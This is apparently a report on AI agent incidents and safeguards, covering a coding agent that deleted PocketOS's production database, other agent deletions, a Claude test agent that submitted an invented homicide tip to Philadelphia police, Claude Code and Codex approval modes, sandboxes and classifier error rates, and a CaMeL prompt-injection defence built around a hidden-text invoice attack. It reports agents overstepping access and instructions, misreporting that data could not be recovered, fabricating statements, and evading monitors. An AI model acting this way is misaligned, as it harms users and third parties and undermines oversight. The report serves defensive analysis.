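
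Tom's Hardware could find no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so the best arguments for them come from other reporting and from what they had already published. Cursor had told users that the agent needs approval for any terminal command by default. It had also warned that its list of pre-approved commands was not a security control, and had advised against the setting that lets the agent run everything without approval. With the default settings, someone at PocketOS should have seen the `curl` command before it ran. Crane doesn't mention in his post how he had configured approvals, which is a significant gap in his case against Cursor. Even when approval is required, though, a person may approve such a command without reading it.

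The model arguably should have stopped and asked, and its failure to do so was a known weakness. In February, Anthropic had published its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The American Bazaar reported that in Anthropic's own tests the model had found and used authentication tokens belonging to other users. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, objects that Anthropic's remedy was to change the prompts in Claude Code, its own coding agent. That change would not have reached a Cursor user. Anthropic could answer that, by disclosing the behaviour, it had warned anyone who gave the model a shell with a powerful token within reach.

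*Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports that the rate of destructive actions on production systems fell from 8.2% with Opus 4.6 to 0.8% with the newer Claude Mythos Preview. These are test results, so they don't give the rate in ordinary work, but the tenfold drop supports the view that better judgment prevents damage. The newer model still took some destructive actions, and such actions are permanent when an API erases data immediately.

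Railway's defence is that its API worked as intended. Scripts depend on an API that carries out authenticated requests without asking for confirmation, the documentation warned that deletion was permanent, and narrower tokens were available. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". But Railway already gave people who clicked a delete button two days to change their minds, and it had no obvious reason to deny API users the same protection.

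Finally, PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane can answer that nothing warned him how much access the token gave, and Abdelwahab largely concedes this.

Railway probably had the best opportunity to prevent the loss. It had already built the necessary control for its dashboard, had learned of an almost identical loss eleven days earlier, and extended the control to the API within days once it tried. But only PocketOS could have arranged an independent backup, which would have protected it even if Railway had changed nothing.

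### Actions that can be undone

Most controls have to catch a bad action before it takes effect, but reversibility gives people time to discover and undo it afterwards. This also helps with the mistakes that Fatmi's design lets through, such as an action that satisfies every rule but shouldn't have happened.

*Soft deletion* marks data as deleted and hides it without erasing it. *Delayed deletion* adds a date on which the system erases the data. In Railway's version, which Abdelwahab describes in a separate post, a program calculates the time of erasure and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. Railway then emails the owner a link to restore it. The delay moves the execution boundary, because the owner can still cancel the deletion up to two days after the agent requests it. The email also reaches the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control, unless the agent reads the owner's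 mail.

The delay also causes problems. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's software repeatedly showed a successful deletion while the volume stayed on the list. The customer tried five times before learning about the 48-hour window. An agent might respond to the same result by looking for another way to delete the volume. In another support thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway said that it could not shorten the wait, which is a problem for anyone who needs to delete sensitive data the same day.

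A delay before one operation becomes permanent may not cover another operation with the same effect. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume. Support staff replied that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but they gave no such assurance for a wiped one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applies here too, to undoing an action instead of permitting it.

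A system can also hold a change before applying it. In May 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that Railway's own agent had erased a crashed database's volume and created a new one, but the agent had only proposed this. Railway stages such changes until the user accepts them, and the screenshots showed that these had been discarded, so the original volume was probably intact.

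A *snapshot* is a copy of the data at one moment. If Railway takes one at 03:00 and an agent ruins the database at 16:00, restoring it loses the thirteen hours of bookings made in between. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous log of changes and can rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. It creates the rebuilt database next to the damaged one, so a company can copy back only the rows it needs. But if someone deletes the whole project or volume, only copies stored elsewhere survive, according to the same guide.

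Backups should be under a different authority as well as in a different place. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the cloud systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, including the copies in other Google regions. The fund survived because it had a backup with another company. For an agent, the equivalent is a backup that none of its credentials can delete. Railway's API includes an operation for deleting backups, so an account-wide token puts those at risk too.

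Some effects can't be reversed by restoring data, but they can be offset by a second action, which engineers call a *compensating transaction*. If the shop's agent refunds €140 by mistake, the shop can charge the customer €140 again. The refund and the new charge both stay in the records, and the charge may fail if the customer has cancelled the card or objects to paying. The agent's operator therefore has to plan the compensating transaction in advance and check that it is likely to succeed.

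Neither method can undo an email that has reached its recipient, or the leak of a password or customer list. A mail program can hold each message for a minute before sending it, much like delayed deletion, but after that minute only a control that acted earlier can help. Even at PocketOS, Railway could restore the bookings but could not undo the disruption on Saturday morning.

### Other deletions

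The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted his production database, even though he had told it to freeze all changes. The agent told him that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway and it worked, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of an accident it caused. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. As at PocketOS, a written instruction had failed to stop an agent that had access to live data.

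Such reports have continued with newer models. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered a case in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for anyone to notice and intervene. A second article, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, describes the deletion as alleged.

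Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season, and the show could not air. The loss may be permanent. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that a year of lecture notes was lost as well as the syllabus. Renumbering pages requires permission to change a document, but hardly permission to delete it.

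These stories are weak evidence of how often agents destroy data. People publicise large losses but rarely report tasks that went well or deletions that were quickly undone. Most of the accounts also come from the person who suffered the loss, who may not know which settings were on. But the accounts show that the problem isn't confined to one coding tool, hosting company or model.

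## A test agent files a false tip on a police website

The agent at PocketOS caused damage using a credential that allowed too much. An agent can also cause trouble without any credential, because much of the web accepts messages from anyone. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up witness statement through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and nobody noticed for ten weeks.

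### An invented sighting

The agent, Haiku 4.5, was running in one of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the case public on 9 October. Haiku 4.5 is a small, fast model that Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls particularly effective at using computers. Its job in the test was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so it had to think of something a visitor might do on a page and then do it. On a page about an unsolved killing with a tip form, the obvious task is to send a tip.

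The model wrote that it might have information about the case. It added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The page contained no description of a perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. The model also left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied. The false tip was not caused by prompt injection.

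The website stored the tip, but the email meant to alert the police went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), so the tip never reached the police unit that vets such messages. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police only then found the tip in their own records.

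The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The October report also describes cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws, reached restricted data and got around limits on their own tools. In separate security tests, which Anthropic disclosed in July and September, models were told they were offline but had internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

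### What the instructions left out

Anthropic instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions. The model didn't log in, open an account or buy anything, and it left the name and contact fields blank, apparently to follow the rule on personal data.

Whether the agent broke the rule against destructive submissions depends on what "destructive" means. Programmers usually use the word for actions that delete or overwrite data, like the one at PocketOS, and a tip only adds a record. A detective might say that false evidence damages an investigation. Novaknown's headline implies that the model disobeyed, while Anthropic says the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's reading is probably the more natural one, but a rule that needs this much interpretation leaves the decision to the model, which the testers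 presumably didn't want.

The five prohibitions protect accounts, privacy, money and data. None covers deceiving a stranger, perhaps because it would seem odd to tell a model not to give false evidence to the police. The omission mattered here because the agent was instructed to find a task and complete it. A person with nothing to report would close the tip page, but the agent could complete this task only by inventing a tip.

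Anthropic also had a reason not to ban forms outright. Search boxes, currency converters and menus that filter shoes by size are all forms, so an agent that took such a ban literally could do little on many websites except read and follow links.

### A longer instruction, a better model or a block

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the instructions. "Never submit a form" would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked all those searches. A more careful line, "never send anything that a person might read and act on", would have prevented the tip and still allowed the searches. It would also have blocked customer-service chats and product reviews, but genuine enquiries and bookings too. Haiku 4.5 seems to have followed most of the rules it had, so it might well have followed this one.

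Another case makes this less certain. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also reports that a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If that model had been told to stop at the last step, as this wording suggests, an extra line of instruction would not have been a dependable control. A careful instruction is also much easier to write after reading about the police tip.

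A model with better judgment would not have needed the extra line. It would have recognised that it had seen nothing and that the police might act on its message, and chosen another task, such as finding the date of the killing. This remedy would have interfered least with legitimate work, because the model could still have searched, booked a table or sent a truthful question. It would also cover situations that no one thought to list. But an operator can't inspect a model's judgment in advance, and a model that handles a thousand pages sensibly may still do something strange on the next.

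Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It attributes most of the cases in the report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip fits this description poorly. The model had nothing true to report, which was an obstacle of a sort, but it faced no restriction. Training a model to stop at restrictions may therefore do little to prevent it from making up a witness statement.

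Training seems to help with related failures. In a simulation based on one of the security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation. Even a 30% rate is far too high for a model's judgment to be the only control.

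The third remedy, a technical block, works whatever the model decides. Browsers send most requests to websites using either GET, which asks for a page and by convention changes nothing, or POST, which sends content for the site to process. A tip form would ordinarily use POST. The program that drives the browser could have blocked every POST request. The model could then have written its statement and pressed the button without the police receiving anything.

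Such a block would break parts of harmless pages, because some sites use POST for searches and many use it to load ordinary content. It would also let through GET requests, which make changes on a few sites. Blocking only government addresses would disrupt other tasks less, but a filter for addresses ending in ".gov" would have missed this site, whose address ends in ".com".

These drawbacks are tolerable in a test. The agent can fill in a form and stop, and the tester can judge the completed form without sending it. Testers can also use copies of websites, as Bechard and colleagues did with their business systems. With either method, testers don't see what follows submission, such as error messages and the later pages of a long application, unless the copy reproduces it. But an agent that handles a company's real insurance claims or supplier orders may have to submit forms all day, and a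 total block would leave it with almost nothing to do.

For tests on live websites, the incident supports Fatmi's claim that control belongs outside the model. Somebody could plausibly have written "no submissions to real sites" beforehand, and software could have enforced it with little effort. But if an agent has permission to submit forms, a check on the type of request would let the same false statement through, because invented and real sightings are submitted in the same way. The remaining protection is the judgment of the model or of a person who reads the message first.

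Anthropic's own first step, turning off live internet access, was a broader block than any of these. It would have stopped the tip, but it also stops every evaluation that needs the real web, which is presumably why the company presents it as temporary. In its September assessment of the security tests, Anthropic had called secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense" and argued that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. In those tests, isolation from the internet was supposed to be the enforced limit, but a configuration error had removed it, so the models were told they were offline when they were not.

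### Seventy-two days in the logs

Anthropic's test logs and the police's tip records both contained the tip. For 72 days, nobody at Anthropic picked out the relevant log, and the police had no reason to think that a message in their spam came from an AI company's test. A legal duty to keep logs, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, would not have helped by itself, because Anthropic had kept its logs.

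The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic notified the police nine days after finding it, but even a phone call on the day of discovery would have come more than ten weeks after the tip was filed.

PocketOS knew within a day that its data was gone because the loss stopped its customers from working. When an agent's mistake affects an outsider, though, the operator may never receive a complaint. Delaying an action helps only if someone checks it before it takes effect. If Anthropic had held every form for 48 hours before sending it, as Railway now does with deleted volumes, the tip would still have gone out unless a person or a program had checked the queue.

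People cannot practically review everything that AI models do. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the stored records of what its models had read, written and done. At one minute each, a person would need about 4,000 working years to review them. The company instead scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

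The results of a search like this depend on where people look and what they look for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed another set in which models also had access, so a break-in from January came to light only in August. On 9 September, the company reported that the much larger search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Nineteen days later, it discovered the police tip. If the tip was among the 481 million transcripts, a reviewer looking for break-ins could have correctly passed over it, because filing a false tip isn't a break-in.

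Using a model as the reviewer adds another weakness, because the agent's written reasoning can mislead it. Anthropic tested its new transcript monitors on the security incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitors rely on the agent's written reasoning, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated.

For a test like the one in Philadelphia, a shorter record would probably be more useful than a better search. The program that drives the browser could save a separate list of everything the agent sent to a website, with the address and the content. The police tip would have been one entry, and anyone who read it would have seen the problem in seconds. A tester who checked the list the next morning could have called the police on Sunday, 19 July, cutting the delay from weeks to hours. The list wouldn't have prevented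 the tip, because it records a submission only after it is sent.

### How serious it was

Anthropic says the cases in the October report "had minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe, in alignment and security terms, than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. The facts largely support this for the police tip. The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems or compromised their data. Even if a detective had read the tip, it offered only a vague sighting, with no description and nobody to call back.

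The police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not "diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide. This is a fair objection, because Anthropic had no part in the spam filter that kept the tip from investigators, and officials have not explained why the filter caught it. The outcome is therefore poor evidence of how safe the test was. The White House more harshly described the report's incidents as a group as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). "Fraudulent" suggests an intention to deceive for gain, which the published account of the tip does not show, although the statement in the tip was plainly false.

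Anthropic's ranking is also less reassuring for someone who wants to use an agent. The company considers the behaviour in the security tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that those tests also ran without the extra safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which the company said would have blocked the behaviour. But filling in a web form is ordinary use, and safeguards against hacking would be unlikely to stop a polite message to the police. A break-in does more harm, but a business that lets an agent browse the web is more likely to encounter something like the false tip.

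## How coding agents ask permission to run commands

A person who read the false police tip before the agent sent it would probably have stopped it. Many coding agents have a built-in check of this kind, called an approval prompt, in which the agent asks a person to confirm an action before taking it. Bin and colleagues count approval and sandboxing among the recurring features of command-line agents. In two of those agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a second model can now answer most of the prompts in the user's place, and this has become the default in Claude Code.

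### From a proposed command to a running one

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the model might propose `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. Claude Code, the program around the model, first compares the command with written rules. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the command run. Claude Code looks for a match in that order, so if an administrator denies every command that begins with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud, no user can make an exception for a harmless one that lists files. When the model joins several commands together, each one needs permission.

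Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so prompts can't change them. A company can also install rules that its employees can't override. But the rules match the text of a command, and more than one command can start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program, and refers users who need one to the sandbox.

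In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a prompt if no rule applies to a command and it isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands. The prompt includes the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about `npm test`, approve it and switch to automatic mode, or refuse. The second option saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same project, so a click meant to approve one action also authorizes later ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

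Manual is one of six permission modes that Anthropic documents:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and a fixed set of read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands within the project |
| Plan | Research only; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Whatever the rules or a second model approve |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
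| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

**The sandbox** limits what a command can do once it runs. In Claude Code, the user has to turn it on. The operating system then enforces the limits, so they also apply to any program the command starts. By default, a sandboxed command can write only inside the project's folder. Its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that allows only approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an agent with free network access could send out a private key, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

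A sandboxed command can still read almost any file on the computer by default, so a sandbox like this might not have hidden the token that the PocketOS agent found. The network limit would have been the obstacle, unless someone had already approved Railway's address.

Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking, because the sandbox's limits apply whatever the command does. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. A developer whose work depends on many outside services might see a smaller drop. The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file-editing tools or MCP servers. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can set Claude Code to refuse to run instead, which is how Fatmi's design treats every failure.

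**Auto mode** hands the decision to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview in March. Anthropic began making it the default in August, and new interactive sessions on every plan now use it unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Deny and ask rules still apply. Claude Code allows most reads and edits within the project and ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, but Claude Code handles attempts to delete something like the user's whole home folder separately, normally by showing a prompt in the terminal.

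Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again with longer reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. It has to judge both what the action would do and whether the user authorized it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server. One default rule covers an agent that meets a login error and looks for other credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did.

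Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's requests, but removes the agent's explanations and tool results. This prevents a persuasive but wrong explanation from affecting the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. However, it also leaves the classifier with less context. For example, if the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

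When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no decision, the action doesn't run.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload changes). The classifier rereads the conversation at each check and treats the limit as a reason to block. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and if the condensed version omits the message, the limit no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

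### Codex asks at the edge of the sandbox

Codex runs commands in a sandbox and asks for permission when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, commands on a user's own machine can write only in the project's folder and temporary folders and have no network access.

Codex users set the sandbox's limits and the approval prompts separately. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writing in the project, or be switched off. OpenAI lists three common approval policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. An agent set to never ask can't get permission to leave the sandbox, so it stays confined unless the user has switched the sandbox off too. Whatever the approval policy, Codex always asks before using a tool that connects it to another app if the tool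 is labelled destructive, so this protection depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly.

By default, approval prompts go to the user, who can send them to a reviewing agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox doesn't change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Users were therefore interrupted three times, instead of the 720 times that manual approval would have required.

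The two designs leave different gaps. Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, even those that destroy unsaved work in the project's folder. Claude Code's classifier is meant to block commands that would discard such work. But if a Claude Code user hasn't turned on the sandbox, no operating-system limit applies to a command the classifier wrongly allows.

Codex's reviewer also receives the results of the agent's tools, which gives it more context but exposes it to text that attackers may have planted there. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving leaks, uploads or running an attacker's code. It refused 90.2% of cases across all their attack categories, which also included deletion and tampering, though they considered many of the missed cases too minor to block.

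### How often the second model is wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. When Anthropic described auto mode's design, it reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It has since added results from a study with paid testers and from attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The rates of dangerous actions let through depend heavily on the test:

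| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | not stated | 7% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic test, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is also the least precise figure, because the classifier missed nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. The later 11% doesn't show that the classifier improved, because the researchers chose clearly dangerous commands for that test. The 9.7% that Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer let through isn't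 directly comparable either, because it comes from a different set of cases, synthetic ones in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

Only one evaluation ran both Claude Code and Codex on the same attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But with no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Anthropic models. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from the models themselves, which makes the result weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. The Codex results are more informative about controls outside the model, because the sandbox and reviewer together cut the attacks'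 success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

These systems fall between Fatmi's position and the view that a careful model is enough. Claude Code's rules and both sandboxes are ordinary software outside the model, as Fatmi wants. The classifier is also outside the agent, but it is a language model, so it can't be a reference monitor. OpenAI says Auto-review "is not a deterministic security guarantee", and Anthropic gives a similar disclaimer about auto mode.

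### Two hundred prompts a day

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the share at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were harmful.

Suppose a developer gets 200 permission prompts a day and one in 1,000 is for a harmful action. That is one harmful action every five days. If the developer catches 60% of them, one still gets through about every 12 or 13 days. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

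Now suppose a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, all of them for harmless commands. The developer gets 32 a day, and one in 160 is harmful. If the developer still catches 60%, 0.08 harmful actions a day get through, the same number as before. The benefit comes from the extra attention each prompt can get. Ten seconds on each of 200 prompts takes 33 minutes, which is enough time to spend about a minute on each of 32. If the developer then catches 90%, only 0.02 harmful actions a day get through, or one every fifty days. The sandbox may also make some harmful commands harmless, which would lower the number further.

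The 60% catch rate may be far too high. In Anthropic's study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. At that rate, the developer with 200 prompts would let a harmful action through about every six days. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

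Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published this study to justify a new default, and the set-up probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

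Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The mode may not explain the difference, because users chose their own, perhaps for different kinds of work. A model graded the sessions, and neither figure applies to sessions that weren't flagged.

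Auto mode would also make errors in the invented example. If its measured error rates carried over, it would let through about 0.03 harmful actions a day and wrongly block 0.8 harmless ones. The developer would see roughly five false alarms for every harmful action stopped. The agent can usually find another route after a block, but if each block halted the work, that many false alarms would be intolerable.

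People who tire of prompts also turn them off. In June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any program. So for many users, the realistic alternative to an imperfect classifier is running commands unchecked.

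### What a person can add

Human approval is useful partly because of what the person knows. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of how people supervise computer-using agents, cites the user's context, preferences and expertise, as well as unexpected events, as reasons to involve a person. For example, a developer may know that a colleague is about to show the test server to a customer, so restarting it now would be a bad idea. No rule covers that, and a classifier can't account for it if nobody has mentioned it in the conversation.

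A person who approves a command can also take responsibility for it and be asked about it later. But a developer who approves commands out of habit is recorded as the approver without having checked anything. The company may then blame the developer for a command that nobody could have judged from the permission prompt.

Careful reading doesn't help when the text of a command doesn't show its effect, as with the `close_tickets.py` script. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally rebuilds a program from scratch but deletes whatever the project's own files specify, so it can be safe in one project and harmful in another. In the paper's experiments, automated approvers that relied on the text blocked both dangerous commands and their safe counterparts. Approvers that had a command's observed effects prevented more harm and blocked fewer safe commands.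 A person reading an ordinary prompt also has only the text, so a list of the files the command would delete would help more than a reminder to be careful.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The survey suggests that warnings alone won't fix the problem. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because the sample wasn't representative and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more quickly. In interviews and observations with 12 people,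 *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often happen without the user noticing, so it is hard to rely on tired reviewers to know when to stop.

Having users write rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or letting a model decide. This counts against the claim that control belongs in written rules outside the model, because a rule works only as well as its author foresaw the situation. But a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred, so the experiment does not show that approval prompts work well.

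People may do better when they review something other than single commands. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. Plans are written in ordinary language and come up far less often than commands. But a plan doesn't determine which commands the agent will run, so approving it can't replace a check at the execution boundary.

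Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An ask rule can require a prompt for commands that make such changes, even in auto mode. A developer who sees three such prompts a day has time to check what each command will do.

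## Keeping web pages and documents from choosing an agent's actions

Approval prompts and classifiers check an action after the agent proposes it. Another kind of defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### An invoice with two account numbers

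Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent, "Pay the invoice that Brandt Paper sent this morning." The invoice is a PDF for €2,300 and shows the supplier's usual bank account, which ends in 4417. Somebody has added a line below the total, in white text on a white background, saying that Brandt Paper has changed banks and that the money should go to an account ending in 9026. The bookkeeper can't see this line, but the agent's software extracts all the text in the file, so the model receives both account numbers.

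This is prompt injection. An ordinary agent is vulnerable to it because the same model reads the invoice and chooses the next action. The agent might pay the wrong account, and it might also send out a copy of the company's supplier list if the hidden text included an instruction to do so.

In CaMeL, the model that chooses the actions never sees the invoice. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the design extends Willison's own proposal from 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. The planner might turn the bookkeeper's request into a program like this one:

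```
invoice = find_invoice(supplier="Brandt Paper", received="today")
details = ask_reader(invoice, "amount and account number")
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The planner receives the bookkeeper's request and a description of the available tools. It writes the program in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
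2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the invoice and attaches a tag recording that the file came from an outside email.
3. The interpreter passes the invoice to the second model, the reader, which has no tools. The hidden line may fool the reader. Suppose it returns €2,300 and the account ending in 9026.
4. The interpreter stores both values with tags showing that they came from the invoice. The planner doesn't see them.
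5. Before calling the payment tool, the interpreter checks a policy. The company might allow payments only to accounts that the user typed or that are in its own supplier register. The account ending in 9026 is in neither place, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the bookkeeper.

The plan and the policy stop different attacks. The request for the supplier list fails because no line of the program sends a list, and nothing in the invoice can add one. Researchers call this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that outside text can't add actions to the plan. The false account number gets past the plan because the plan calls for an account number and this is one. To stop it, the interpreter has to track where the number came from, which is called *data-flow tracking*. Willison's 2023 design lacked this tracking, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit the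 gap to have a document sent to the wrong address.

This protection covers only what the policy checks. The amount also came from the invoice, so hidden text could raise it to €23,000, and a rule about accounts wouldn't block the payment. The rule would also refuse a genuine change of bank as well as a fraudulent one, and somebody would have to phone the supplier to find out which it was. A better plan for this task would take the account number from the supplier register and only the amount from the invoice, so that the invoice could not affect where the money goes.

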